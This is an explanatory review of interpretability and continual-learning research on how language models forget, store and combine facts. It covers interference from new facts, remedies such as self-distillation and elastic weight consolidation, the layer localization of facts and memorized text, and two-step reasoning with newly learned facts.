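Interference is one possible explanation for the losses. Alternatively, the model might have run out of room for new facts, or training on unfamiliar facts might have taught it to answer questions whether or not it had learned the answers. To test these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee.

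The model learned all the invented facts, from a thousand to a million of them, whether it was given name-like places or random identifiers. Learning a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points, however many there were. A million identifiers should have taken up about as much room in the model as a million names and given it just as much practice at answering. The results hardly changed when Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries used as answers with invented names or random labels. A million name-like places still lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points, and a million identifiers lowered it by about 4.

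They also made names of intermediate kinds, by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like name with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal vectors for these names were to those for real cities, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on old facts |
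|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is good evidence for the overlap account, because the similarities existed before the model learned anything about the invented places. The losses aren't proportional to similarity, since identifiers did little harm even at 0.45, but the theory predicts only the order of the losses.

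### How to protect old facts

The oldest remedy is rehearsal, the interleaved learning that worked in the penguin example. It requires the original training data, which someone fine-tuning a language model often doesn't have. In 1995, Anthony Robins found a way to do without that data in small networks. He fed random inputs to a trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these input-output pairs into the new training. French reports that the pairs greatly reduced forgetting, though not as much as real old items would have.

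Self-distillation also uses a network's own earlier outputs. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and kept a frozen copy. They then trained the model on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for drifting away from the copy:

loss = loss on the training data + λ · KL(copy, model)

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model still learned 93% of the new facts, and its accuracy on old facts fell about 2 points from its peak instead of 15. With a stronger penalty, it forgot less but took much longer to learn the new facts.

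The best-known alternative is elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It restricts changes to the weights rather than to the outputs:

loss = loss on the new data + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before the new training, and Fᵢ is an estimate of how important the weight is for the old task. Important weights are therefore harder to change. Computing Fᵢ normally requires data from the old task, but Kaplan and colleagues used a sample of known facts instead.

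After ordinary fine-tuning, the model kept 78.0% of the old facts, compared with 82.6% with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and 90.8% with self-distillation. Penalizing all weight changes equally preserved 80.9%. A stronger EWC penalty preserved 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44% of the new facts. Low-rank adapters preserved 83.4%, slightly more than EWC with the weaker penalty. While an adapter is switched on, it can respond to old subjects whose keys resemble the new ones.

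The associative memory may explain why the penalties on weights did so little. The size of ΔW depends on the new key and the new answer, but not on any old key. A penalty on its size therefore discourages a harmless change as much as a change of the same size that makes the model place Milan in Greece. EWC penalizes changes to some weights more than others, but it treats each weight separately, whereas a key is a pattern across many. Self-distillation acts directly on the answers' probabilities, where the interference appears.

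Another experiment supports this explanation. Kaplan and colleagues applied the penalty only to the 76 tokens that the frozen copy ranked as most likely at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary. After learning 10,000 name-like places, the model lost about 3 points. When the penalty was applied to 76 random tokens instead, the model lost about 10 points, as many as with no penalty. The benefit therefore came from protecting the plausible answers, which are the most likely to compete.

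### New facts in the wrong places

If a new fact can change the scores for old subjects, it should also appear in answers where it doesn't belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this with 1,320 short texts, each built around one of 12 keywords for colors, places, jobs or foods. One text makes fanciful claims about hurricanes and ends by linking joy with the color vermilion. After training on it, a model wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion", and began describing sand and human skin as vermilion too.

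Sun and colleagues call this priming, and measure it by how much more likely the keyword becomes after unrelated prompts on the same theme:

priming = average of (probability after training / probability before training)

The researchers trained on each text separately, including it in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of other training data. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword, in its place in the text, before training. When that probability was below about one in a thousand, the keyword tended to leak into other answers. Above that, it hardly leaked. The pattern held for three model families, PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama. Three presentations of a text were enough to produce the pattern, even when they were 20 batches apart. The pattern was much weaker when the text was only in the context window.

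Overlap could explain part of this. Prompts about colors presumably have similar keys, and vermilion leaked much less into prompts about countries or jobs. A surprising keyword also starts with a large gap between uₐ and ū, so training has to make a larger change. But Sun and colleagues found that priming rose with memorization only in PaLM-2, not in Gemma or Llama, and they say they still don't know the mechanism. In an earlier paper, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun and other colleagues found that facts that conflict with common knowledge primed a model much more than randomly scrambled text did. Scrambled text is presumably surprising too, so surprise may not be the whole explanation.

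Sun and colleagues reduced priming by making the keyword less surprising. They rewrote the texts that had caused the most priming, adding intermediate ideas that led up to the keyword. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and about 50% in the other two models, and the models still learned the original text.

Another remedy is to discard the largest weight changes after training. When Sun and colleagues trained PaLM-2 on a text and then discarded the largest 8% of the changes, priming fell by a median of 96%, but the model still remembered the text about as well as before. Keeping only the largest 15% had preserved both the memory and the priming, so they had expected the largest changes to be essential. The largest 8% seem to have caused most of the priming without being necessary for the memory.

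### Is the old knowledge gone?

McCloskey and Cohen counted a sum as forgotten when the network got it wrong. Hetherington and Seidenberg soon tested how quickly a network could relearn instead, based on a nineteenth-century method for studying human memory. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything often relearned it very quickly, although later studies found cases in which they didn't. French describes rats that seem to have lost an old memory more completely. The rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 seconds again. They learned the 40-second wait no faster the second time, as if they had never learned it before.

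Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter form of this test to language models in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

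Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, whose answers were not in the retraining data. The model got nearly 100% right when they retrained it from the point reached after those 150 steps, and 96% when they retrained it from the end of training on the new people. They call this spurious forgetting. In their view, the model had kept nearly all of the knowledge but had lost its alignment with the task, the ability to apply that knowledge to those questions.

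One study found that much of the loss of old knowledge began in the lowest layers. Freezing those layers during the new training raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while elastic weight consolidation (EWC) raised it only to 13%. Mixing a fifth of the old data into the new training raised it to 77%.

In October 2026, Palit and colleagues showed in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that old facts can return without retraining on old data. They taught a small transformer about two groups of invented people, A and B, whose hometowns and other details came from separate lists. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose details came only from B's lists. Recall of facts about A collapsed before the model had learned much about the new people. As the model learned more about them, recall of A partly recovered, even though A never reappeared in training. It later declined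 slowly.

The explanation again involves overlapping keys. All questions about hometowns have similar keys, so when each new fact pushes the model toward a city on B's list, the pushes add up and affect its answers about everyone's hometown. Cities on B's list now outscore A's, but the order among A's cities hardly changes, so the facts are hidden rather than erased. Transformers also rescale their internal vectors to a fixed length, so a large shared shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one person from another. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift interferes, and training reverses it. Smaller changes that affect each old fact differently keep accumulating and cause the slow decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the change in the scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

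They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Old facts came back when the new facts were random details about invented people, but not when the new facts were the manufacturers of real products. The kind of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the shared shift remained useful and training never reversed it. Even then, removing the strongest direction from each matrix's weight change brought back most of the old facts, with some loss of the new ones. Removing a random direction had no effect.

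The original fact about Milan also survives in the associative memory. Italy still scores 1.0, and subtracting the change for Bergadena would give Italy the highest score again. But after thousands of new facts, each changing Milan's scores differently, there is no single change to subtract.

The losses that Kaplan and colleagues measured may be closer to this slow erosion. Their old and new facts often had the same answers, as with B and the new people, and Palit and colleagues found that undoing the shared shift barely helped when answers were the same. The internal vectors for old subjects also moved relative to one another, rather than all shifting together. But Kaplan and colleagues leave open whether some old facts were still in the weights and the model only failed to recall them.

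## In which layers have facts and memorized text been found?

Most early studies of where models store knowledge examined facts learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. Later studies also examined facts learned in fine-tuning and passages that a model can reproduce word for word. The layers where knowledge has been found vary with the kind of knowledge and sometimes with the method used to find it.

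### Facts from pretraining

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, using 1,000 factual statements. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single clean activation could undo much of this drop in two places. One was the last position of the prompt in the top layers, as expected, because the model produces its answer from there. The other was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where restoring the running sum at layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss.

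Meng and colleagues then tested separately what attention and the feed-forward layers add to that sum. At the subject's last token, restoring the feed-forward contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. In another test, they restored the clean sum at one layer but kept the feed-forward outputs at that token noisy. Restoring the sum at the lowest layers then no longer helped, so a clean sum there helps mainly because the feed-forward layers above can process it. Keeping the attention outputs noisy instead made no comparable difference.

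Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network take in the subject and add its properties to the running sum, and attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact, and designed an editing method to test this. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. In GPT-J, attention in the earliest layers also had a strong effect at the subject's last token, probably because the model was combining the tokens of names that span several tokens.

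Causal tracing shows where a clean activation helps, but not what the activation contains or how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied that route in the same two models. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

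Their main tool interferes with attention. In each layer, attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. For a position r, a head computes a query vector q, and for each position c up to r it computes a key k and a value v, which are unrelated to the keys and values of feed-forward layers. The head then adds the following to the running sum at r:

O · Σ_c s_rc v_c, with s_rc = softmax(q_r · k_c / √d + M_rc)

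The share s_rc determines how much position r takes from position c, O is the head's output matrix, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. M_rc is normally zero for earlier positions. Setting it to minus infinity makes s_rc zero, so nothing passes from c to r in that layer. Geva and colleagues cut the links to the last position in a few neighboring layers at a time.

Cutting the links from the subject to the last position in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Cutting the links from the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45%. The last position therefore seems to receive "is owned by" first and information about Beats Music afterwards.

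To see what information about the subject had accumulated by then, Geva and colleagues translated the running sum at the subject's last token into words, using the step that normally turns the top layer's vector into a prediction. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the 50 top-scoring tokens for Iron Man included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top tokens for a typical subject were distinctive words from Wikipedia passages about it. Zeroing the feed-forward outputs at that position for ten consecutive early layers reduced this share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

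The answer was usually far down the list, at an average rank of about 1,000, even when attention later picked it out. In 68% of the prompts for GPT-2 XL, the answer was the top token in what at least one attention layer added to the last position, compared with 31% for feed-forward layers. Some attention heads also seem to hold facts themselves. When attention picked out the answer, the weights of at least one head directly linked a token of the subject's name to the answer in 30% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, most of these heads were in layers 24 to 45.

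Early layers thus add many of the subject's properties to its representation, and attention later extracts the one needed to complete the prompt. Translating activations into words is only approximate, especially in early layers, but the knockout results don't depend on it. The account is also compatible with the peak that Meng and colleagues found, because by the middle layers the early ones have already contributed to the sum at the subject, and most of the copying to the last position has not yet happened. However, both maps are averages over many facts. Hochman and colleagues found that more than one set of layers can often produce the same answer, so a single fact may not have one location that matches the average.

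### Facts from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning lets researchers compare a model's weights before and after it learns a fact. Nief and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used this comparison to separate two routes to an answer. They fine-tuned four models, each with one to three billion weights, on 1,000 invented film casts. Each cast appeared in ten wordings, half of them like short articles and the other half like questions with answers or brief announcements. They then tested the models with prompts of the form "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with".

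Dynamic weight grafting can apply the fine-tuned weights only while the model processes "Brad Pitt" and use the original weights everywhere else. The fine-tuned weights can then add the co-star to the running sum there, and the original weights may carry that information to the end of the prompt. Nief and colleagues call this enrichment. If the fine-tuned weights are used only at the last position, the information about the name that reaches that position includes nothing from fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned weights may still be able to find the matching co-star, which they call recall.

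New weights at both the name and the last position nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model in all four cases. New weights everywhere except those two places gave almost no right answers. Whether one route was enough depended on the model:

- In Gemma, recall alone put the right name among the top five answers 53% of the time. It was also strong in Llama 3, but much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.
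- Enrichment seemed strongest in GPT-2 XL, the only model that still did well with its original weights at the last position and new ones everywhere else. The other three then scored close to zero, so enrichment did not suffice for them on that prompt.

Nief and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 XL has more room for enrichment because it has more layers, and that newer models have attention mechanisms better suited to recall. They did not test either explanation.

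The routes depended more on each other when the training was closer to ordinary use. When Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rewrites of each, the two routes together again nearly matched full fine-tuning, but each alone was weaker than with the invented films. The same happened with a learning rate ten times lower and unrelated text mixed into the training. Stricter scoring, such as accepting only the top answer, also made each route look weaker. One route may therefore have been enough partly because the training was intensive, its sentences were repetitive, and the scoring was lenient.

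The same matrices process every token, so grafting by token position shows when the new weights matter but not which of them matter. To find out which, Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse, the tendency of language models to learn a fact only in the order the training text states it. They trained one copy of each model on the casts with the names in only one order, and another on both orders. The first copy had been trained on the task but lacked the facts in the reverse order. They then transplanted weights from the second copy into the first to see which ones supplied the missing facts.

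In Gemma and Llama 3, the feed-forward layers and attention output matrices in the last quarter of the network, used only at the last position, restored most of the performance. Leaving out the output matrices lowered top-five accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3. The rest of the attention weights could come from the copy that lacked the facts, as long as it had been trained on the task. Fine-tuning seems to have given attention a reusable way of looking up co-stars, while the link between two particular actors depended mainly on late feed-forward layers and the matrices that feed into them.

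The grafting results suggest that feed-forward layers play a larger role in producing the answer than Geva and colleagues found, but the two interventions remove different things. Knocking out attention cuts the last position off from the subject, so attention will look essential wherever the fact is stored. Grafting leaves the flow of information in place and changes only the weights that process it. The grafting tests also cover only direct recall, and the layers that matter may differ for questions that combine two facts.

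### Text memorized word for word

To recite a passage, a model has to produce dozens of tokens in the right order, not just one name. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with 12 layers, the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 passages from its training data. The model continued 442 passages perfectly for another 50 tokens. For 12,422, it made a mistake within the first 11 tokens of its continuation.

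They then computed gradients, which measure how strongly the model's error on a passage would respond to a small change in each weight. For the memorized passages, the lower layers accounted for a larger share of the gradients, in both the attention and feed-forward layers. The matrix that computes the values for attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out. This head mostly attended to rare words, which can matter a great deal to a recitation. In one passage, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the model began generating text, made its first mistake come 45 tokens earlier.

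To test the map, Stoehr and colleagues trained the model for ten steps to stop reciting the passages while continuing other text as before. Training only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients worked at least as well as training all of them and did less damage to other text. Training a random 0.1% did not achieve this. The selected weights can control the recitation, but the experiment doesn't show that they contain the passages. Memorization also wasn't confined to these weights, since the gradients pointed to several layers and components.

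The low layers are typical of only some memorized text. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) studied passages that Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion weights could continue perfectly for 32 tokens. They recorded how much each token attended to every earlier one and trained small image-recognition networks to sort the resulting patterns into categories. If the model processes two proposed categories the same way, the networks should confuse them.

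An existing division of text into four categories did poorly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of only 65 out of 100 on its worst category. A division into three scored at least 89 on every category, and still did clearly better after a correction for the smaller number of categories. The three categories were text the model had not memorized, text it had to recall, and text it could largely guess because about half or more of the continuation followed from the beginning, as when a list repeats a pattern.

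In the largest model, which has 36 layers, guessed text stood out most in layer 6 and recalled text in the last layer. Attention to the few tokens immediately before the next one distinguished recalled text. Dentan and colleagues also found that 54% of the passages in the earlier study of GPT-Neo were computer code, which is easy to guess because its syntax is strict. The head in layer 1 may therefore contribute more to guessing than to memory. Dentan and colleagues looked only at attention and did not intervene on the model. Their results show which layers distinguish the two kinds of text, but the passages themselves could still be stored in feed-forward weights.

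Memorization appeared more concentrated in image classifiers, which memorize labels instead of passages. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini and colleagues (2023) tested the idea that networks memorize unusual training examples in their last few layers. They measured gradients, reset individual layers to earlier stages of training, and retrained the reset layers without the memorized examples. Most layers proved unnecessary for classifying the memorized examples, and those that mattered were generally not the last ones. Memorization often depended on only about five neurons or channels, which are groups of units that detect the same feature across an image. A label contains much less information than a passage of text, so the result may not apply to memorized passages.

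In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (November 2026), Nguyen, Norman and Reddy ruled out guessing by training transformers on random sequences of 100 zeros and ones. Some of their models had one layer of attention followed by a feed-forward network. Halfway through training, the researchers replaced all the sequences with new ones. The models learned the new set and catastrophically forgot the old one. But when the researchers restored the old feed-forward weights and kept the new attention weights, the models recalled the old sequences better than chance, without further training.

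A simple classifier was more than 80% accurate at identifying, from attention's output, which of 1,000 unfamiliar sequences the model was reading. The same kind of classifier stayed well below 50% when given the feed-forward output. This suggests that attention passes on which sequence is being read and the feed-forward weights supply the next digit. The film experiments showed a similar division, where attention had learned the task and late feed-forward layers were needed for the particular fact. However, restoring the old feed-forward weights brought back only part of the lost recall, so the changes in attention mattered too. Because the network had a single attention layer, it also can't show at what depth a larger model would store the sequences.

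Memorizing one set of sequences helped these models memorize a second set with fewer presentations, and the largest one-layer model memorized some new sequences after seeing them once. Complementary learning systems theory says that such rapid learning of arbitrary material happens in a separate store. Here the learning happened in ordinary shared weights, but the network still lost the old sequences, as the theory would predict.

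### How far to trust the maps

Nobody knows where ordinary training stores a fact or a passage, so it is hard to check whether a localization method has found the right place. In a 2024 benchmark, Chang, Thomason and Jia got around this by putting new information into a small set of weights they had chosen, then seeing whether localization methods found those weights. In another test, they took text the model had memorized in its normal training, switched off the neurons each method selected, and checked whether the model could still recite the text.

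The two tests ranked the methods in mostly the same order. This is encouraging, because planted information could easily have been a poor guide to how training stores information naturally. But the selected neurons were not specific to the target text, since switching them off also harmed recall of other memorized text. A method can therefore find weights that matter for a passage without separating it from other memorized text, as an engineer would need to do to remove only that passage.

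Methods can also disagree about the same text. When Stoehr and colleagues used activation patching instead of gradients, it pointed to different components.

Another reason for caution is that a weight change can have much of its effect in parts of the network whose weights did not change. In October 2026, Zuo, Huang and Wang, in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, fine-tuned a 24-layer model on four sets of instructions, programming tasks and dialogues. They attached low-rank adapters only to the attention matrices that compute queries, keys and values, leaving the feed-forward weights unchanged. They then intervened on the output of each attention and feed-forward block and measured how much the probability of the model's preferred next token changed. Feed-forward blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total effect and attention blocks for 41.6%. The feed-forward share was between 57% and 60%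 for every dataset.

The adapters change what attention adds to the running sum, so every later feed-forward layer receives a different input. Someone who tried to locate the fine-tuned weights from these effects alone would conclude that most of them were in blocks where no weights had changed.

Part of the 58% may have nothing to do with fine-tuning, because intervening on a whole block also disrupts what it did before the adapters were added. When Zuo and colleagues scored the layers of models without adapters, the scores correlated at 0.63 to 0.89 with those after fine-tuning, so the measure partly reflects how much a layer matters in general. In a cleaner test, they replaced a block's output with the output it gives when the adapters are off and left the rest of the adapted model running. They report that feed-forward layers again carried some of the adapters' effect. The training data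 taught skills and styles of response rather than new facts, so the exact shares may differ for a fact like John Doe's city.

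## Does the layer that takes up a fact decide whether the model can reason with it?

Most of the experiments that located facts in particular layers tested direct recall. But to answer a question about the language people speak in John Doe's city, the model has to find Tokyo and then use Tokyo to find Japanese. If it answers straight away, it has to do both in a single pass through its layers. Three groups of researchers have looked for the layers that hold facts a model can use this way, and their results point to different ones.

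### Why a fact can arrive too late

For each token, a model runs its layers once, from bottom to top. Suppose the weights of layer 20 in a 32-layer model link Tokyo to Japanese. If layer 8 adds Tokyo to the running sum at John Doe's name, attention can copy it to the end of the prompt in time for layer 20 to turn it into Japanese. If Tokyo first appears at layer 28, layer 20 has already run and can't use it. The model can still complete "John Doe lives in", because the answer is Tokyo itself.

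A new fact that serves as the second step has the opposite problem. Suppose the model has learned who the mayor of Tokyo is, and someone asks for the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. The model has to identify the city as Tokyo before it can use the new fact. If the fact is stored in weights below the layer where the model identifies Tokyo, those weights have already been applied by then, so the fact can't help.

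Writing down the intermediate answer removes both constraints, because once the model has produced the word "Tokyo", it processes that word from layer 1 like any other word in the text.

### One new fact and one old one

Feng and colleagues tested both cases on OLMo-7b, with twenty new facts in each. Their questions about which language people speak in John Doe's city use the new fact first. To test questions that use it second, they taught the model that each invented person is the mayor of some city, then asked for the mayor of the city with a certain landmark. The model already knew the languages and the landmarks.

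Feng and colleagues divide the model components that produce such an answer into three groups. A component is an attention head or a feed-forward layer at one token position. Informative components hold the new fact in their changed weights. Upstream components turn the prompt into an input, such as a representation of John Doe, that triggers the informative ones. Downstream components turn the retrieved fact into the final answer, for example Tokyo into Japanese.

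Grafting identifies the informative components, because giving one of them its new weights makes the right answer more likely. For a downstream component, Feng and colleagues keep the original weights but supply the input that the component receives in the fine-tuned model:

downstream score = R(new input, original weights) − R

where R is the log-probability of the right answer in the original model. The score is high if the component could already process Tokyo and lacked only the input. For an upstream component, they replace its output with an average output and measure how far R falls:

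upstream score = (fall in R with new weights in later layers) − (fall in R with original weights in later layers)

This score is high if the later layers depend more on the component once they contain the new fact.

Feng and colleagues estimated these scores with gradients, and the results matched the order in which the model would have to take the two steps. For the language questions, the informative components were mostly early and middle feed-forward layers at the person's name, and the downstream components were in late layers at the last position. For the mayor questions, the upstream components were early and middle feed-forward layers at the landmark's name, and the new fact was mostly in late feed-forward layers at the last position. Some late attention heads also held part of the new facts.

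To check this, they trained only some of the 32 layers and froze the rest. The table shows the average number of wrong answers, out of about 19, that the model ranked above the right one. Zero is perfect, and guessing would give about 9.5.

| Layers trained | Language questions (new fact first) | Mayor questions (new fact second) |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
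| Last 8 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| None | 9.25 | 9.50 |

Training only the first 24 layers or only the last eight on the new facts was enough for perfect direct recall. But the model with the facts only in its last eight layers did poorly on the language questions, and the one with the facts only in its first 24 did poorly on the mayor questions. On the mayor questions, training only the last eight layers worked better than training every layer, perhaps because it forced the facts into the layers where the model could use them to answer these questions.

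Resetting layers after ordinary training gave the same division. When Feng and colleagues restored the last eight layers to their original weights, the model could still name the mayor of Tokyo almost perfectly, but it did about as badly on the landmark questions as if those layers had never been trained. Its answers to the language questions did not get worse.

These results depend on the training settings. With a learning rate about three times higher, OLMo-7b learned the facts just as well but did clearly worse on the two-step questions. Llama 3-8b, Gemma 2-9b and Qwen 2-7b could also combine new facts with old ones, but less well and only at some learning rates. The test is also fairly lenient, since the model only has to rank the right answer above a short list of alternatives rather than produce it.

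### Facts a model can state but not use

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) had earlier found, in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, that the wording of the training text matters a great deal. They invented twenty countries with capitals and gave each capital an animal it was famous for. Copperton, the capital of Andoria, was famous for its lions, for example. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on direct statements in about ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton."

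Another copy was trained on the same facts only indirectly. A typical passage assigned colors to Copperton and three other cities, then ended by stating that the capital of Andoria was colored green. To predict "green", the model had to identify which city was the capital. The colors applied only within that passage, and Copperton appeared in it no more often than the other cities.

LLaMA 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, then scored as follows:

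| Test | Trained on direct statements | Trained on indirect passages |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

Guessing would give about 50% on the question about speed, so the first copy had little success there. A larger model didn't close the gap. LLaMA 3 70B, fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, got 35.0% of the two-step questions right after training on direct statements and 91.2% after training on indirect passages.

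Zhang and colleagues argue that direct statements mostly teach a model which words occur together. As evidence, they compared the probability of the right capital after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after the same words followed by "not". After training on direct statements, the two probabilities were nearly equal. After training on indirect passages, the capital was much more likely without the "not".

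Zhang and colleagues then reset the weight changes layer by layer, once from the bottom up and once from the top down, and tested the model after each step. In the models trained on direct statements, answers to simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers, and resetting those layers had no effect on answers that required reasoning. In the models trained on indirect passages, both kinds of answer depended on the lowest third of the layers. They concluded that the middle layers hold the word associations and the lowest third holds the facts in a form the model can reason with.

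This suggested a way to improve what a model learns from direct statements. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on them, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers, and trained it on the same text again. They reasoned that once a model can predict "Copperton" from word associations, its error is close to the minimum, so further training does little to improve the model. Resetting the upper layers raises the error again but keeps what the lower layers have learned. Accuracy on the two-step questions rose from 38.8% to 51.2% in the smaller model and from 35.0% to 46.2% in the larger one.

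But training only the lowest third of the layers from the start gave just 40.5% in the smaller model. Zhang and colleagues think the word associations were stored in the lower layers instead when no others were available. The lowest layers could therefore hold either kind of knowledge, and restricting training to them was not enough to produce the useful kind.

The gains were smaller on real facts. On a set of recent changes to Wikipedia, LLaMA 3 8B answered 27.4% of multi-step questions correctly before fine-tuning and 61.3% after training on direct statements. Resetting the upper layers during training raised this to 66.2%, but rewriting the facts as indirect passages helped more, raising it to 74.6%.

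### Moving a fact to another layer

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap between stating facts and using them. They fine-tuned six models, with one to eight billion weights, on 1,000 facts at a time from biomedical and academic databases. Each test question combined two facts, both new to the model. For example, they trained a model on the facts that a certain protein is expressed in embryos and that the drug Mecasermin targets that protein, then asked it which drug targets the proteins expressed in embryos.

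Qwen-2.5-7B learned 99.6% of the biomedical facts but answered only 12.4% of the two-step questions correctly. The other five models scored between 8% and 18% on these questions, and all six scored lower on the academic ones. A model that learned only ten facts got two of its five two-step questions right, but accuracy stayed low across the range from 100 to 10,000 facts.

Dai and colleagues then tried moving what the model had computed to a different layer. They ran a two-step question and saved the vector at the word "embryo" after one layer, such as layer 22. They ran the same question again, replaced the vector at that word after another layer, such as layer 12, with the saved one, and let the model continue. This adds nothing from outside the model. They repeated it for every pair of layers and counted a question as recovered if any pair produced the right answer.

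By this measure, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 12.4% to 50.4%. That is an upper bound on what moving the vectors can achieve. No one could get this accuracy in practice, because the best pair of layers can differ from question to question, and finding it requires knowing the answer. A model with 28 layers also has 784 pairs, so the model gets hundreds of chances at each question.

To see how much any disturbance would help, Dai and colleagues inserted the vector from an unrelated question instead, which gave 19.4%. But they tried this only once per layer, always at the layer the vector came from, so the control had far fewer chances to succeed by luck. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Vectors from the direct question about embryos, rather than the two-step question, worked for largely the same pairs of layers, with a correlation of 0.80. There was also a clear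 pattern in the pairs that helped most, with vectors moved from either early or late layers into the middle of the network.

The results for late vectors fit the idea that the model recalls a fact too late for its middle layers to use. Moving a late vector back to those layers lets them process it. Asking the model to reason in two written steps should help for the same reason, and it raised accuracy to 39.0% without any patching. The results for early vectors are harder to explain, since those vectors were available before the middle layers ran. Dai and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is present but not in a form or place that the middle layers can use. The layers in between may also add something that interferes, because moving an early vector up skips them.

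They also tracked models that each learned the facts for a single question. With low-rank adapters, these models could recall the facts after about ten passes over the data. About a third eventually answered the two-step question, typically about six passes later. The information needed to answer it was often already present when the model first recalled the facts. At that point, patching produced the right answer in 73% of the LLaMA-3.1-8B runs that later succeeded, compared with 12% without patching.

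Like Zhang and colleagues, Dai and colleagues argue that training stops too soon. A model that can state the facts makes almost no errors on its training data, so there is little left to move the knowledge to where reasoning could use it. They therefore added a term to the training loss that pulls a middle layer toward a later one:

loss = loss on the answers + λ · ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

Here h_mid is the vector at the subject's name halfway up the network, and h_late is the vector at the same name three-quarters of the way up. Training treats h_late as fixed, so the term changes only the weights up to the middle layer. With λ = 1, accuracy on two-step questions, without any patching, changed as follows:

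| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

Accuracy rose in every model and with every random seed, and recall of the single facts stayed above 97%, but the models still got more than four out of five questions wrong. In some pilot runs on Qwen2.5-3B, pulling layer 11 toward layer 18 raised accuracy from 10.2% to 15.3%, as expected, but pulling layer 18 toward layer 11 raised it to 15.9%. The benefit may come partly from making the two layers more alike, and not only from bringing late knowledge down to the middle. Pulling two late layers together helped much less, and applying the term to the words just before the subject did not help.

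### Why the studies point to different layers

| Study | New facts in each question | Training text | Where usable knowledge seemed to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | One | Direct statements in one wording | First 24 of 32 layers for the first step, last 8 for the second |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two | Direct statements or indirect passages | Lowest third of the layers |
| Dai and colleagues | Two | Questions with answers | Early and late layers, but effective only when moved to the middle |

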